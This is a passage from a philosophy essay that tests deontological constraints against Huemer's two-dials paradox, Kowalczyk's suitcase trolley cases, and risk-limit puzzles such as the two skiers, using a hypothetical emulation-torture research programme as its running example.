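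He targets the principle that some ways of harming a person are wrong even when they produce a greater but comparable benefit for others. By "comparable" he means roughly the same in size and kind, as when a surgeon kills one patient to save five. The principle leaves open what to do when vastly more is at stake, so absolutists and threshold deontologists both accept it, and only consequentialists reject it. A threshold deontologist therefore can't escape the paradox by moving the threshold.

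### The two dials

Mary works in a prison where two people, A and B, are being tortured unjustly with electric shocks. She cannot stop the torture, but she can reach two dials. The first increases A's pain and reduces B's by twice as much. The second increases B's pain and reduces A's by twice as much. Mary turns the first dial and then immediately the second. In the table, positive numbers are benefits.

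| What Mary does | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the first dial | −1 | +2 |
| Turns the second dial | +2 | −1 |
| Turns both | +1 | +1 |

If both prisoners start at pain level 3, turning the first dial raises A to 4 and lowers B to 1, and turning the second brings them both to 2.

Turning only the first dial seems clearly to violate A's rights, because Mary tortures him more severely for B's sake. Huemer adds that B's relief may depend on somebody receiving the extra current in A's machine, in which case Mary also uses A as a means. The same is true of the second dial and B. But turning both dials reduces the pain of both prisoners and affects nobody else. If a single dial had lowered each prisoner's pain by one level, nobody would have objected to Mary turning it.

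Huemer relies on two principles. The first, Individuation Independence, is that whether behaviour is permissible cannot depend on whether it counts as one action or several. He models it on Galileo's objection to Aristotle, who thought that heavier bodies fall faster. If someone ties a musket ball to a cannonball, then on Aristotle's view the pair should fall faster than the cannonball alone if they count as one object, but slower if they count as two, because the musket ball would hold the cannonball back. How fast things fall can't depend on how we count them, and Huemer thinks the same is true of right and wrong.

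The other principle, Two Wrongs, is that if doing X is wrong, and doing Y is also wrong given that one does X, then doing both is wrong. The phrase "given that" is needed for cases like the following. Suppose Sam must cut a red wire and a blue wire at the same moment to defuse a bomb, and cutting only one will set it off. Cutting the blue wire alone would be wrong, but given that he is cutting the red one, he must cut the blue one too, so the principle does not forbid him to cut both.

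The argument then has six steps:

1. If doing X is wrong, and doing Y is wrong given that one does X, then doing both is wrong.
2. If the deontological principle is true, turning the first dial is wrong.
3. If the deontological principle is true, turning the second dial is wrong given that Mary turns the first.
4. So if the deontological principle is true, turning both dials is wrong.
5. But turning both dials is not wrong.
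6. So the deontological principle is false.

Individuation Independence prevents the deontologist from replying that "turning both dials" is not really an action and so needs no verdict of its own.

The prison is only an illustration, and any two acts with the same pattern of harms and benefits would do. A version about bank transfers works less well. In it, a hacker takes a little money from each of two customers and gives each of them more. A reader of *the biggest problem with deontology the aggregation problem* objected that the combined act still involves hacking into a bank. That objection is fair because the bank has a complaint of its own, but in the prison only A and B could have a complaint.

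### Consent and compensation

Many deontologists would say that whether Mary may turn both dials depends on consent. A would not agree to her turning only the first dial, but he might agree if she also turns the second, and B might agree to the second if she also turns the first. If both agreed, Mary would wrong neither of them by turning both dials.

Huemer replies that the prisoners might refuse to consent. Prisoner A may be so indignant at being tortured that he rejects any increase, even though he would rather Mary turned both dials than neither. His refusal would not be irrational, since someone who would rather a mugger punched him than shot him does not thereby consent to the punch. If Mary needed the prisoners' consent to each increase, she would have to leave them both at level 3 when both would prefer level 2.

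The economist Bryan Caplan objected that we may not vaccinate a person who foolishly refuses, however much good it would do him, so perhaps Mary may not help the prisoners against their will either. Huemer, in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value Book Club*, answered that nobody needs a person's permission to stop torturing him, or to torture him less. But on common deontological views, Mary needs permission to increase one prisoner's pain for the sake of the other. So an appeal to consent seems to produce the paradox, because it forbids turning each dial but allows turning both. Huemer's answer is convincing, because a patient has a right to refuse an injection, but it is hard to see what right a prisoner would exercise by insisting on more torture.

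Another suggestion is that the second dial does not harm B, because B's pain falls from 3 to 2 over the whole episode. Huemer asks us to imagine Jane, a sadist who finds a malfunctioning torture machine whose current is steadily falling. She turns it up enough to offset part of the fall. Her victim's pain still decreases overall, but she has obviously tortured him.

Huemer denies that turning the second dial is permissible as compensation to A for the first. Mary might owe A compensation, he says, but she may not take it from B. Similarly, a thief who has stolen $100 from one person may not steal $50 from another to repay the first. And if Mary would have turned the second dial even without having turned the first, it is doubtful that she was compensating anyone.

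The deontologist could instead make an exception for acts that belong to a set that benefits everyone concerned. Huemer considers this ad hoc and offers two cases against it. In one, Mary finds A at level 4 and B at level 1, and a single dial would bring both to 2. Somebody turned a different dial earlier, which hurt A and helped B, but Mary has lost her memory and does not know whether she or another guard did it. It would be strange if she had to find out before deciding, since the prisoners have the same rights either way. In the other case, Mary turns only the first dial and leaves her job. Ten years later, in another prison, she finds the same two men on the same machines and turns the second dial. Most deontologists would say that she acted wrongly both times. If so, Huemer argues, they should say the same when the gap is one second.

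### Judging the plan as a whole

The best reply is that turning the first dial isn't wrong if Mary is also going to turn the second. A might complain that his pain would have fallen to level 1, not 2, if she had turned only the second dial. But B's pain would then have risen to level 4. Mary could have given A that outcome only by wronging B, so A had no right to it. She was entitled only to turn both dials or neither, and A is better off if she turns both. B can make the same complaint about the first dial, and Mary can give him the same answer.

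*Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility* (Portmore 2016) defends a theory that supports this reply, though Portmore developed it for a different problem. Portmore argues that we should first assess the most complete courses of action open to a person, and then treat a part as permissible if it belongs to a permissible whole. For example, suppose the best thing you could do is open a bag of cookies and eat just one, but if you opened it you would eat them all and be sick. If we judge each act by its own consequences, you must open the bag and eat one, and you must also not open the bag. Portmore's theory avoids this conflict because if opening the bag and eating one is permissible, then so is opening the bag. Similarly, if Mary may turn both dials, she may turn the first, and the second step of Huemer's argument is false.

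This reply works fairly well for the ten-year gap. Mary had no plan that included both dials, so each act has to be justified on its own, and neither can be. The reply works less well if Mary loses her memory, because she would need to know whether she was halfway through a plan. Huemer finds that implausible, but what someone may do often depends on the past. A bank clerk who cannot remember whether a customer authorized a payment has to look it up. The comparison is imperfect, since the customer agreed to something and B did not. The reply is most convincing when Mary turns both dials at once, and becomes less convincing the longer she pauses between them.

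*Should Deontologists Assist With Wrongdoing?* divides the two acts between two people, so they can't be defended as parts of a single plan. Each of two perpetrators can reduce one victim's suffering by two units while adding one unit to the other's, but only if you press a button that enables them both to act. The paper argues that deontologists must condemn what each perpetrator does, and that it is wrong to do something whose only effect is to enable serious wrongs. Yet pressing the button reduces each victim's suffering from level 3 to level 2.

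A deontologist should probably press the button and give up the principle about enabling wrongs. The principle is attractive because of cases like giving a knife to a murderer, where somebody ends up worse off. The person at the button chooses the whole outcome, as Mary does, and no one has reason to object to it. But the essay gives a good reason not to make the exception too broad. If any event could count as part of the beneficial set, almost any killing would qualify. Someone who kills Jim to save five people could point out that medicine saved Jim's life as a small child, and that Jim is better off with both the medicine and the killing than with neither.

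Huemer thinks consequentialism is the only natural solution, because a consequentialist approves of turning each dial as well as turning both. He admits that this also means approving of the surgeon, and that he can say little to make that easier to accept. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) also finds the reverse problem for absolutists, describing pairs of acts that are permissible separately but wrong together.

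### Three people in suitcases

Mary knows that both prisoners will benefit, but in *People in Suitcases* (Kowalczyk, 2022), everyone benefits only in the sense that everyone's chances improve. A, B and C are each trapped in a suitcase. Two of the suitcases are on a track in the path of a runaway trolley, and the third is on a footbridge above. Somebody has just shuffled the suitcases, so nobody knows who is where. You can push a lever that drops the suitcase on the footbridge onto the track, which kills the person inside and stops the trolley. Pushing the lever lowers each person's chance of dying from two-thirds to one-third.

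All three people have reason to want you to push. But pushing kills one person as a means of saving two, and most deontologists forbid that when everyone can see who is on the bridge.

*The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, a blog post by Bentham's Bulldog (2026), defends this argument. A reader on LessWrong objected that whoever is in the suitcase on the footbridge is certainly not better off. That is true of the outcome, but A has no more reason than B or C to think that he is that person, and each of them would sensibly ask you to push. Deontologists have their own reason to care about this, because Nozick defended constraints on the ground that the victim gets no "overbalancing good from his sacrifice", whereas each of these three people does get one, judged by what anyone knows beforehand.

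Kowalczyk shows that a natural compromise, allowing pushing only while nobody knows who is where, goes wrong when people learn more over time. Suppose the lever is so rusty that you must start pushing at 12:00 and continue until the trolley arrives, and that at 13:00, before it arrives, everyone will see who is where. At 12:00 pushing is in everyone's interest, so you start. At 13:00 it is no longer in the interest of the person on the footbridge, so you stop. The two people on the track still die, as they would have if you had never pushed, and the person on the footbridge is mildly traumatized by learning how close he came to being killed.

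You might foresee this and not start. But foresight leads to a worse outcome in a second case, where the lever works instantly and you can push it at 12:00 or 13:00. If you push at 12:00, the two survivors have to listen to an extra hour of screaming, so waiting would be better for them and no worse for the victim. However, you know that by 13:00 you would see who the victim is and refuse to push. So you push at 12:00, and the two survivors suffer needlessly.

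You could instead make a plan and keep to it after you learn who is on the footbridge. Thomson once defended a view like this. She allowed killing one person to save others if it was once in the interest of everyone in the group that whoever turned out to be the one would be killed, and all that has changed is that people now know who it is. This avoids both kinds of pointless trauma, but it makes the distant past matter too much. Suppose you predicted in 1990 that A, B and C would be in this situation in 2020. Whether you may kill the person on the footbridge could then depend on whether you also predicted who would be in which suitcase. And since there may have been some such moment of ignorance before any killing, we could no longer be sure that pushing a man off a footbridge is wrong even in the ordinary case.

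A stricter deontologist would refuse to push even when nobody knows who is where. In reply, Kowalczyk adapts an argument by Caspar Hare, adding a second track with another trolley and three suitcases of sand in the same positions. Each of three buttons moves one person to the matching position on the second track, where the suitcase on the footbridge then falls and stops the trolley. Pressing A's button lowers A's risk of death from two-thirds to one-third and affects nobody else, so it is hard to see how pressing it could be wrong. The same is true of B's button and C's. But pressing all three has the same result as pushing the original lever. The strict deontologist therefore prefers pressing one button to none, two to one, and three to two, but also prefers none to three.

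Preferences that run in a circle can lead to a bad choice. Suppose a timer offers the same options in sequence, and you may stop it at any stage:

| When you stop the timer | Who moves to the second track |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Nobody, and the survivor is mildly traumatized |
| 12:30 | A, B and C |
| 13:00 | A and B |
| 13:30 | A |
| Never | Nobody |

At 13:30 you should stop the timer for A's sake. At 13:00, expecting that, you should stop it for B's sake, and at 12:30, by the same reasoning, for C's. So at 12:00 you are choosing between moving nobody and moving all three. Moving all three amounts to pushing the lever, so you stop the timer immediately. If you had never stopped it, the same two people would have died and the survivor would have escaped the trauma. Kowalczyk constructs a similar circle, without any uncertainty, for a deontologist who kills only when no one, including the victim,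 ends up worse off.

*Ignorance, Beneficence, and Rights* (2020), by Kieran Setiya, argues that not knowing who will die does matter to the ethics of killing. According to Kowalczyk, Setiya thinks you may either push or not push when nobody knows who is where, because a person's interest in surviving is hard to weigh against his autonomy. But in the rusty lever case, this view still lets you start at 12:00 and requires you to stop at 13:00.

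The most promising reply is to keep to the plan only if the people involved actually agreed to it. Another LessWrong reader imagined a mad scientist who is about to assign seven friends at random to the roles in a trolley problem. The friends have time to talk first, and the fair thing is to commit to pulling the lever, whoever ends up where. If they all agree to do this and not to back out, the victim has authorized his own killing. An agreement made thirty years ago can reasonably affect what people may do now. Hardly anyone has made one like this, so pushing a man off a footbridge remains wrong in the ordinary case.

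The reply does not help when nobody can ask the people in the suitcases. The deontologist must then accept one of the drawbacks that Kowalczyk describes. Many people would also let the person on the footbridge change his mind, just as volunteers in medical research can normally withdraw. If he did, the agreement would fail when it was most needed.

Kowalczyk's conclusion that deontology does not take individual people seriously goes too far. The pointless harm in most of these cases is a mild trauma, and a deontologist could reasonably accept a little of that to keep a theory that protects people from being killed merely because it would help others. But the harm is still a real drawback of the theory, and deontologists who say that constraints exist for the sake of each person should find it embarrassing.

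### One programme or a thousand trials

The example programme differs from both puzzles because its victims don't benefit from it. A deontologist can therefore condemn the whole programme without denying anything as obvious as the claim that Mary may turn both dials. But whether the programme is permissible still shouldn't depend on how we count acts, as it does under a fixed threshold of 1,000 expected lives.

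| How the laboratory divides the programme | Expected lives saved by each act | Fixed threshold of 1,000 | Expected lives saved per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 acts of 1 trial | 8 | Fails | 8 |
| 10 acts of 100 trials | 800 | Fails | 8 |
| 8 acts of 125 trials | 1,000 | Passes | 8 |
| 1 act of 1,000 trials | 8,000 | Passes | 8 |

The same 1,000 copies suffer and die in every row, and the risk of catastrophe falls by the same amount. Yet a researcher acts wrongly a thousand times if she starts each trial by hand, and not at all if she writes a script to run them all. Worse, a laboratory that planned only 100 trials could make its programme permissible by torturing and killing 25 more people.

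If a defender of the fixed threshold counts acts by counting decisions, a laboratory will choose whichever count suits it, since it can have its board approve the whole programme in one vote or have a committee approve each trial. Judging the plan as a whole, as in Mary's case, gives a single answer, but the programme passes only because it is large. Looking at the whole plan helped Mary because everyone in it gained, whereas enlarging the laboratory's plan only adds victims.

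The defender could also say that the threshold applies to the size of the threatened disaster, not to the number of lives the act can be expected to save. Eight billion lives are at stake however the laboratory divides its work. But then torturing someone would be permissible even if it barely reduced the chance of the disaster.

The problem disappears if the requirement is a ratio of lives saved to victims, because that ratio is 8 in every row. Cook reads Nagel's example of fifty deaths as a ratio of about 50 to 1. The programme fails at that ratio however the laboratory divides it, and would always pass at 5 to 1. This assumes that every trial contributes equally. If the results were worthless until the last trial was complete, someone who applied a ratio of 50 to 1 to each trial separately would forbid the first 999, which save nobody, but allow the thousandth, which saves an expected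 8,000 lives with one victim. When trials depend on one another like this, we have to apply the ratio to the whole plan.

A fixed threshold is therefore plausible only for a wrong with a single victim, and anyone who extends it to a research programme needs something like the per-victim view.

### Agreement before copying

An emulation could face a case much like the suitcase case. Suppose she has a fault that will soon destroy her and any copies of her. With her agreement, the laboratory makes two copies, so there are now three people, and draws lots. It tests a repair on the loser, who dies, and uses the results to save the other two. Before the draw, each of the three has a two-thirds chance of survival instead of none.

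Whether the volunteer's agreement binds her copies depends on whether she survives as each of them. If she does, all three made the agreement, and the only question is whether the loser may withdraw. If the copies are different people, as in the example programme, the laboratory should ask all three again after the copying and before the draw, even though they remember agreeing. They would probably agree, since they have the same reasons the volunteer had.

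The example programme offers a volunteer much less, since it lowers her risk of dying by only one in a million. If the laboratory chose its 1,000 subjects by lot from among her copies, there would have to be more than a billion copies for each one's chance of being chosen to be smaller than the reduction in her risk, even ignoring the year of suffering. The figure is the same for a single trial, which has one victim and lowers the risk by one in a billion. A volunteer might still agree for the sake of everyone else, but her consent would then have to justify the experiment, since it would not be in her own interest.

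The analogy fails completely if the laboratory makes copies only to harm them, as the example programme does. In Kowalczyk's case, A, B and C exist before anyone shuffles the suitcases, and the trolley will kill two of them unless somebody acts. A copy made to be a subject is in danger only because the laboratory made it. The volunteer may wake up unsure whether she is the original or the copy, but that does not give the copy a chance of being spared. Thomson's exception does not apply either, because the copy never belonged to a group whose members all stood to gain.

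The laboratory might try to restore the lottery by making 2,000 copies, choosing half of them at random as subjects and letting the rest live long and happy lives. Each copy would then have an even chance of a good life. But once the copies exist, the laboratory could let all 2,000 live such lives. The lottery therefore halves each copy's chance of a good life in return for reducing her risk of dying in a catastrophe by one in a million.

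## The skier: when a violation is only probable

Every copy in the example programme is certain to suffer, but harm in real experiments is seldom certain. A researcher who alters an emulation may expect no harm and still be unable to rule it out, so she doesn't know whether she is about to violate anyone's rights. Smith and Jackson (2006) raised this problem for absolutists in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, using the case of a skier.

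A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save them only by shooting him. He may be trying to murder them, or he may have no idea that anyone is below. Suppose you accept that one may kill a would-be murderer to protect his victims, but may never kill an innocent person, even one who is about to kill others by accident. Suppose you also think there is a 4 percent chance that the skier is innocent.

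### A limit on risk

A natural suggestion is that the constraint applies only when the probability of violating it reaches a set level, called the risk limit. If the risk limit is 5 percent, you may shoot the skier when the probability that doing so violates the constraint is below 5 percent.

A risk limit concerns how likely an act is to wrong someone, whereas the threshold in threshold deontology concerns how much harm the act averts. Killing a person you know to be innocent to save ten exceeds any risk limit and falls far short of a threshold of a thousand lives. Shooting the skier also saves only ten, but it is within the risk limit, so the constraint does not apply and there is no threshold to reach. An absolutist can therefore accept a risk limit while rejecting every threshold. Ellis's charge that thresholds are arbitrary can also be made against the number 5.

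The more serious difficulty appears when there are two skiers, a version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* sets out. They are on different paths, and each is about to kill a different group of ten. Each has a 4 percent chance of being innocent, and whether one is innocent tells you nothing about the other. Shooting either is within the limit. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

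1 − 0.96² = 7.84 percent,

which is over it. So you may shoot one skier, and you may shoot the other, but you may not shoot both.

You could reply that we should judge each shot separately, without also judging the pair. But a good enough marksman could kill both skiers with one bullet, and that single act would carry the whole 7.84 percent risk. It is hard to believe that killing both skiers is wrong if it takes one bullet but permissible if it takes two.

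### A thousand small risks

The example programme has the same problem if its trials become much safer. Suppose the alteration now has a 0.1 percent chance of making each copy suffer gravely, independently of the others, and the laboratory keeps every copy running afterwards instead of deleting it. We set aside the lesser wrong of experimenting on the copies without their consent. Each trial is then fifty times safer than the limit requires.

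| Trials | Chance that at least one copy suffers | Expected number of victims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 51 | 4.97% | 0.051 |
| 52 | 5.07% | 0.052 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |

The last figure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰. Each trial is permissible, yet the programme will probably cause somebody grave suffering. The risk limit makes a great difference here because each trial saves 8 expected lives, which is too few to override the constraint but easily enough to outweigh a 0.1 percent chance of one victim when the constraint does not apply.

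Huemer argues that no absolute rule can deal with cases like this. If the rule forbids any act that might violate it, it forbids nearly everything, since almost anything you do might break a promise you have forgotten making. If it forbids only acts that are certain to violate it, it will hardly ever apply. Forbidding only acts whose risk of violation exceeds some limit avoids both results, but it conflicts with a principle he calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong: if you may do each of two things whether or not you do the other, you may do both.

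One possible solution is to count earlier risks towards the limit, so that the laboratory must stop after 51 trials. Huemer tests this idea on criminal courts. Suppose it is always wrong to punish the innocent, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the risk limit, or 1 in 20,000. Even with this strict standard, the courts would almost certainly punish someone innocent over millions of trials, so the rule would forbid having them. If each juror instead answers only for the risks she has taken herself, two members of the same jury may need different standards of proof because one has served before. The laboratory could easily exploit this version by having twenty researchers run fifty trials each, which would complete the programme while keeping each researcher below 5 percent.

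### Each person's own risk

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) think the mistake is to add up risks to different people. A constraint protects individuals, so the relevant probability is that of violating any one person's rights. Neither skier faces more than a 4 percent risk of such a violation, so you may shoot both, with one bullet or two. By the same reasoning, no copy in the safer programme faces more than a 0.1 percent risk, so the laboratory may run all thousand trials, or a million.

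This fits the idea that rights belong to particular people, and it explains why a court system can be acceptable even though it will punish someone innocent. The problem remains when the risks all fall on one person. If the laboratory used the same copy for every trial, each trial would be permissible, but the first 52 together would not be. Huemer concedes that such cases are rarer, and a laboratory can avoid them by using a new copy each time.

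His other objection is more damaging. A soldier in a just war can end it in any of three ways, each of which would save many times more lives than it cost, and the risk limit is 10 percent:

- He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent non-combatant.
- He can bomb a building with 500 people inside. There is a 10 percent chance that they are all innocent, and otherwise they are all combatants.
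- He can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people.

Only shooting the brother puts any particular innocent person at more than a 10 percent risk. If the soldier's only choices are to shoot the brother or destroy a city, the rule therefore requires him to destroy the city.

Emulations strengthen this objection, because a laboratory can create the people among whom it spreads the risk. The original programme is certain to torture and kill 1,000 copies. If the laboratory made 21,000 copies and let a computer pick the 1,000 subjects at random and start the trials at once, each copy would face a risk of 4.8 percent. If the benefits were large enough, the rule would then allow 1,000 certain killings because the laboratory had made 20,000 more people. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch could reply that the copies may object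 to the lottery itself. They would be right, but it would follow that a low risk to each person is not enough to make an act acceptable.

### Tarsney's fifty percent

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to show that a risk limit need not be arbitrary. He relies on stochastic dominance, a way of comparing options whose results are uncertain. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely to. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket dominates even though it pays less if the coin lands heads, because it gives the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning $2. There seems to be no reason to choose a dominated option.

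Tarsney applies this to a man who has tickets to a big game but vaguely remembers promising to help his friend Petunia paint her house that afternoon. He would enjoy the game more than the painting, but he believes the duty to keep promises is absolute, so for him keeping one is better than any enjoyment and breaking one is worse than any boredom. If there is a 50 percent chance that he promised, his prospects are as follows.

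| Chance of a result at least as good as | Painting | Going to the game |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise | 100% | 100% |
| Painting when he had not promised | 100% | 50% |
| Seeing the game when he had not promised | 50% | 50% |
| Keeping a promise | 50% | 0% |

Painting dominates, so he should paint. If the chance that he promised were 49 percent, neither option would dominate. Seeing the game would give him a 51 percent chance of a result at least as good as seeing it with no promise broken, while painting would give him a 49 percent chance. The 50 percent limit follows from the structure of absolutism, so nobody has to pick it.

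A 50 percent limit is far too high for grave wrongs. It would let a judge sentence a defendant who had a 49 percent chance of being innocent. Tarsney recognizes this and describes his result as a minimum to which deontologists may add stricter rules, but those rules would need their own justification. In his simple cases, the argument also depends on treating a kept promise as supremely good. If painting were worth the same modest amount whether or not the man had promised, it would not dominate until the promise was certain. This makes the argument harder to apply to the laboratory, because it would be odd to say that a researcher achieves something supremely good every time she leaves a copy alone.

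For the two skiers, Tarsney proposes judging each choice separately and permitting a set of choices if each one in it is permissible. You may shoot both skiers with one bullet if you could also have shot either alone, because you are then making two choices with one movement. But if you can only shoot both or neither, you face a single choice with the combined risk, and you may have to let twenty people die. Tarsney calls this extremely counterintuitive. Under this proposal, laboratory researchers who can start each trial separately may run all thousand, even with a single command. If their equipment can only run all the trials or none, they face one choice with a 63 percent risk, which exceeds both Tarsney's limit and the 5 percent limit.

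Tarsney accepts this drawback because he thinks an absolutist must accept a similar one. Suppose someone may take a 1 percent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then a thousand people may each do so, with different potential victims. It seems to follow that one person may take all thousand risks over her lifetime, or all at once, or with a master button that triggers a thousand separate buttons, or with the master button alone. A small change to this last case links the risks so that exactly ten innocent people will die, and another lets her know their names. She may therefore kill ten people to save 10,000, which an absolutist denies. Tarsney thinks the absolutist's least bad option is to reject the step that removes the separate buttons.

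A threshold deontologist who requires a thousand lives per victim can accept this conclusion, since 10,000 is exactly a thousand for each of the ten. But if the series starts with a 1 percent risk taken to save one person, it ends with killing ten people to save a thousand, which is only a hundred per victim. She must then reject the initial risk or find her own place to stop in the series. So she cannot choose a risk limit without considering her threshold.

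### What an absolute rule could look like

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves which kinds of absolute rule could handle risk. A satisfactory rule would have to give a verdict on every act. It would forbid some acts that might violate nothing and permit some that might violate a constraint. It would treat morally equivalent acts alike, so calling a thousand trials one programme would not change the verdict. If someone had to choose between two acts that did equal good, it would permit only the less wrongful one.

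A rule that judges an act only by that act's risks, without comparing it with the alternatives, cannot meet these conditions. Such a rule needs a cutoff, and if the moral importance of each risk doesn't depend on the others, enough acts below the cutoff will together amount to one above it. The rule also forbids every available act when all of them are above the cutoff, so it cannot favour the least bad. Maximizing expected moral value does not save absolutism either if every good adds its full value, because enough good will then outweigh any wrong.

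Lee-Stronach shows that two other rules succeed. One tells people to minimize expected wrongdoing and consider benefits only to break ties. It would forbid even the first trial, because not running it puts no copy at risk, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of suffering would be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this approach implausibly fanatical, which seems right.

The other rule caps how much good consequences can count. In the encyclopedia's illustration, killing an innocent person counts for −1,000 and saving lives counts for at most 100, however many are saved. No benefit can then justify a certain killing, but a large enough one can justify a risk of up to 10 percent. Suppose that a copy's grave suffering also counts for −1,000. A trial with a 0.1 percent risk of causing it then has an expected harm of 1. Averting the catastrophe counts for at most 100, and the trial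 raises the chance of averting it by one in a billion, so the expected benefit is at most one ten-millionth. The rule therefore forbids the trial, because the expected harm is at least ten million times the expected benefit. This result holds only if a tiny chance of saving everyone should count for so little.

If the value of saving lives has a ceiling, an additional life can count for strangely little near that ceiling. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, imagines a charity president who will save 5 million lives just by getting to work. He could save one more on the way by taking a particular car, which costs a dollar more to drive. If saving 5 million lives already comes close to the ceiling, saving one more can be worth less than the dollar.

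Lee-Stronach defends the ceiling by arguing that the moral value of doing good depends on not doing wrong to achieve it, an idea he traces to Kant. This is plausible as a judgement about the person who acts, since we give little credit to a philanthropist who tortures a child to fund a hospital. But the hospital's patients have as much to lose by dying as anyone else, and it is unclear why their claim to be saved should weaken because of what somebody else did.

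### Ignoring small risks

Another way to approve the safer programme is to treat a 0.1 percent risk as no risk. This goes further than a risk limit, which only stops the constraint from applying and still counts the danger against the act. Several philosophers have defended similar views, but Barrington argues that ignoring small risks leads to bad decisions.

A probability cutoff makes permissibility depend on how finely we describe the possibilities. Suppose we may ignore anything less likely than 0.3 percent. Boris wants to test a missile that has a 0.4 percent chance of hitting a building with 100 civilians inside. Doris wants to test one that has the same total chance of going astray, split evenly between hitting a building with 99 people and hitting another with 101. Only Doris may fire, because each of her possible accidents falls below the cutoff. A laboratory could likewise get a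 6 percent risk past a 5 percent limit by recording it as a 3 percent risk of terror and a 3 percent risk of despair.

Someone who ignores a risk also has no reason to reduce it. In another of Barrington's cases, a doctor has a vaccine with a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient, and finds that adding a chemical would turn it bright pink and make it a hundred times more dangerous. If both risks are small enough to ignore, she has no reason to prefer the original. A laboratory that ignored a 0.1 percent risk would likewise have no reason to choose a gentler alteration, or to install a switch that would end a copy's suffering if it began. This seems to be the most important objection in practice, because a laboratory in this position owes its subjects such precautions.

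Under Barrington's own rule, an agent discards any act with too much expected wrongdoing and then chooses the best of the rest, counting every risk in full. The rule gives the right ranking in Huemer's war case because expected wrongdoing depends on how many people might die. Suppose the laboratory's limit is 0.05 expected victims, equivalent to a 5 percent risk to one person. A single trial has 0.001 expected victims and is permitted. The whole programme has one expected victim, so it is ruled out if the laboratory chooses it as a whole, but every trial is permitted if the laboratory chooses them separately. The rule therefore does not solve the two-skier problem.

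A limit on acceptable risk also lets people get around a prohibition by leaving the forbidden act to chance. Barrington describes a gun with 99 of its 100 chambers loaded, pointed at a woman called Amber. Firing it is forbidden even to prevent many deaths. But someone could decide to toss several coins and fire only if they all land heads, with enough coins to bring the risk under the limit. Five coins would be enough for a limit of 5 percent. Barrington doubts that any absolutist who accepts small risks can avoid this result, and admits that the result is difficult to justify.

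### Combining the risk with the threshold

Huemer thinks moderate deontologists have a simpler answer. If a violation that is sure to happen gives a reason of some finite weight against acting, a violation with probability *p* gives a reason of *p* times that weight. With a threshold of a thousand lives saved per victim, an act with a 0.1 percent risk of harming one victim must save at least one expected life. Each trial saves 8 expected lives, and the whole programme, with one expected victim, saves 8,000 when it needs to save 1,000. The threshold is met by a factor of eight whether the laboratory counts its trials as one act or many. The laboratory still has a reason to make every trial safer.

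On this approach, the acceptable risk depends on the benefit, and no separate risk limit is needed. The laboratory could run trials with up to a 0.8 percent chance of grave suffering if the threshold is a thousand lives, and up to 16 percent if it is Nagel's fifty. The skier case gives some reason to doubt the thousand-life threshold. At that threshold, a 4 percent chance that he is innocent means you may shoot him only if doing so saves at least forty people, so you would have to let him kill ten although he is almost certainly a murderer. Anyone who is confident that you may shoot him should put the threshold for killing an innocent person in his position at 250 lives or fewer. The threshold for killing a bystander may be different, because the skier endangers the others even if he is innocent.

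The two approaches differ most when a single unknown fact affects every victim. Suppose the laboratory returns to the original programme, in which every copy certainly suffers and dies if it is conscious, but the researchers think there is only a 4 percent chance that emulations are conscious. Either all the copies are victims or none is, so the chance of wronging anyone is 4 percent whether there is one copy, a thousand or a billion. A 5 percent risk limit would permit all three cases, and so would a limit on each individual's risk. Weighing the risk gives forty expected victims for a thousand copies. If a thousand lives must be saved for each expected victim, the programme would have to save 40,000 expected lives, five times as many as it does.

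## A one-in-a-million cut in the risk of catastrophe: do tiny chances add up?

The hidden bomb will certainly kill a million people unless someone acts, whereas the laboratory in the example programme will almost certainly save nobody. In all but one case in a million, the AI catastrophe either never happens or happens despite the research, and the laboratory has tortured and killed 1,000 people for nothing. The 8,000 lives saved is an average over all million cases.

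Defenders of thresholds have mostly discussed disasters that are sure to happen, so it is unclear what their view implies about a slight reduction in a risk. The view could be extended to such cases in at least four ways.

| Reading | What an act must do to meet the threshold | Hidden bomb | Example programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lives | Save enough lives, after multiplying by the change in probability | Passes | Passes a fixed threshold of 1,000 but fails at 1,000 per victim |
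| Probable danger | Address a catastrophe that is likely if nobody acts | Passes | Depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is |
| Effective remedy | Have a substantial chance of averting the catastrophe | Passes, if torture works | Fails |
| Separate claims | Offer individual people gains that are large enough to set against the victim's loss | Passes | Fails |

### Multiplying lives by probability

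There is a good argument for counting expected lives. Suppose a million cities each face a one-in-a-million chance of destruction this year, from unrelated causes. Someone who ignored each of these chances because it was tiny would, on average, let one city be destroyed. Multiplying the lives at stake by the probability of losing them is the simplest way to give each small chance its share of the total.

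With 8 billion lives at stake, an act meets a threshold of 1,000 if it lowers the probability of extinction by 1.25 in 10 million, an eighth of the programme's reduction. But extinction would also prevent the existence of everyone who would have lived later. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) cites an estimate of at least 100 trillion future people from Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue for giving priority to the far future. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) arrives at 10<sup>17</sup> by assuming that 10 billion people at a time live for 100 years each until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in about a billion years. If these future people count towards the threshold, a far smaller reduction in risk would meet it.

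| Lives at stake | Cut in probability worth 1,000 lives | Expected lives the programme saves | Expected lives saved per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.25 in 10 million | 8,000 | 8 |
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 1 in 100 billion | 100 million | 100,000 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | 1 in 10 trillion | 10 billion | 10 million |
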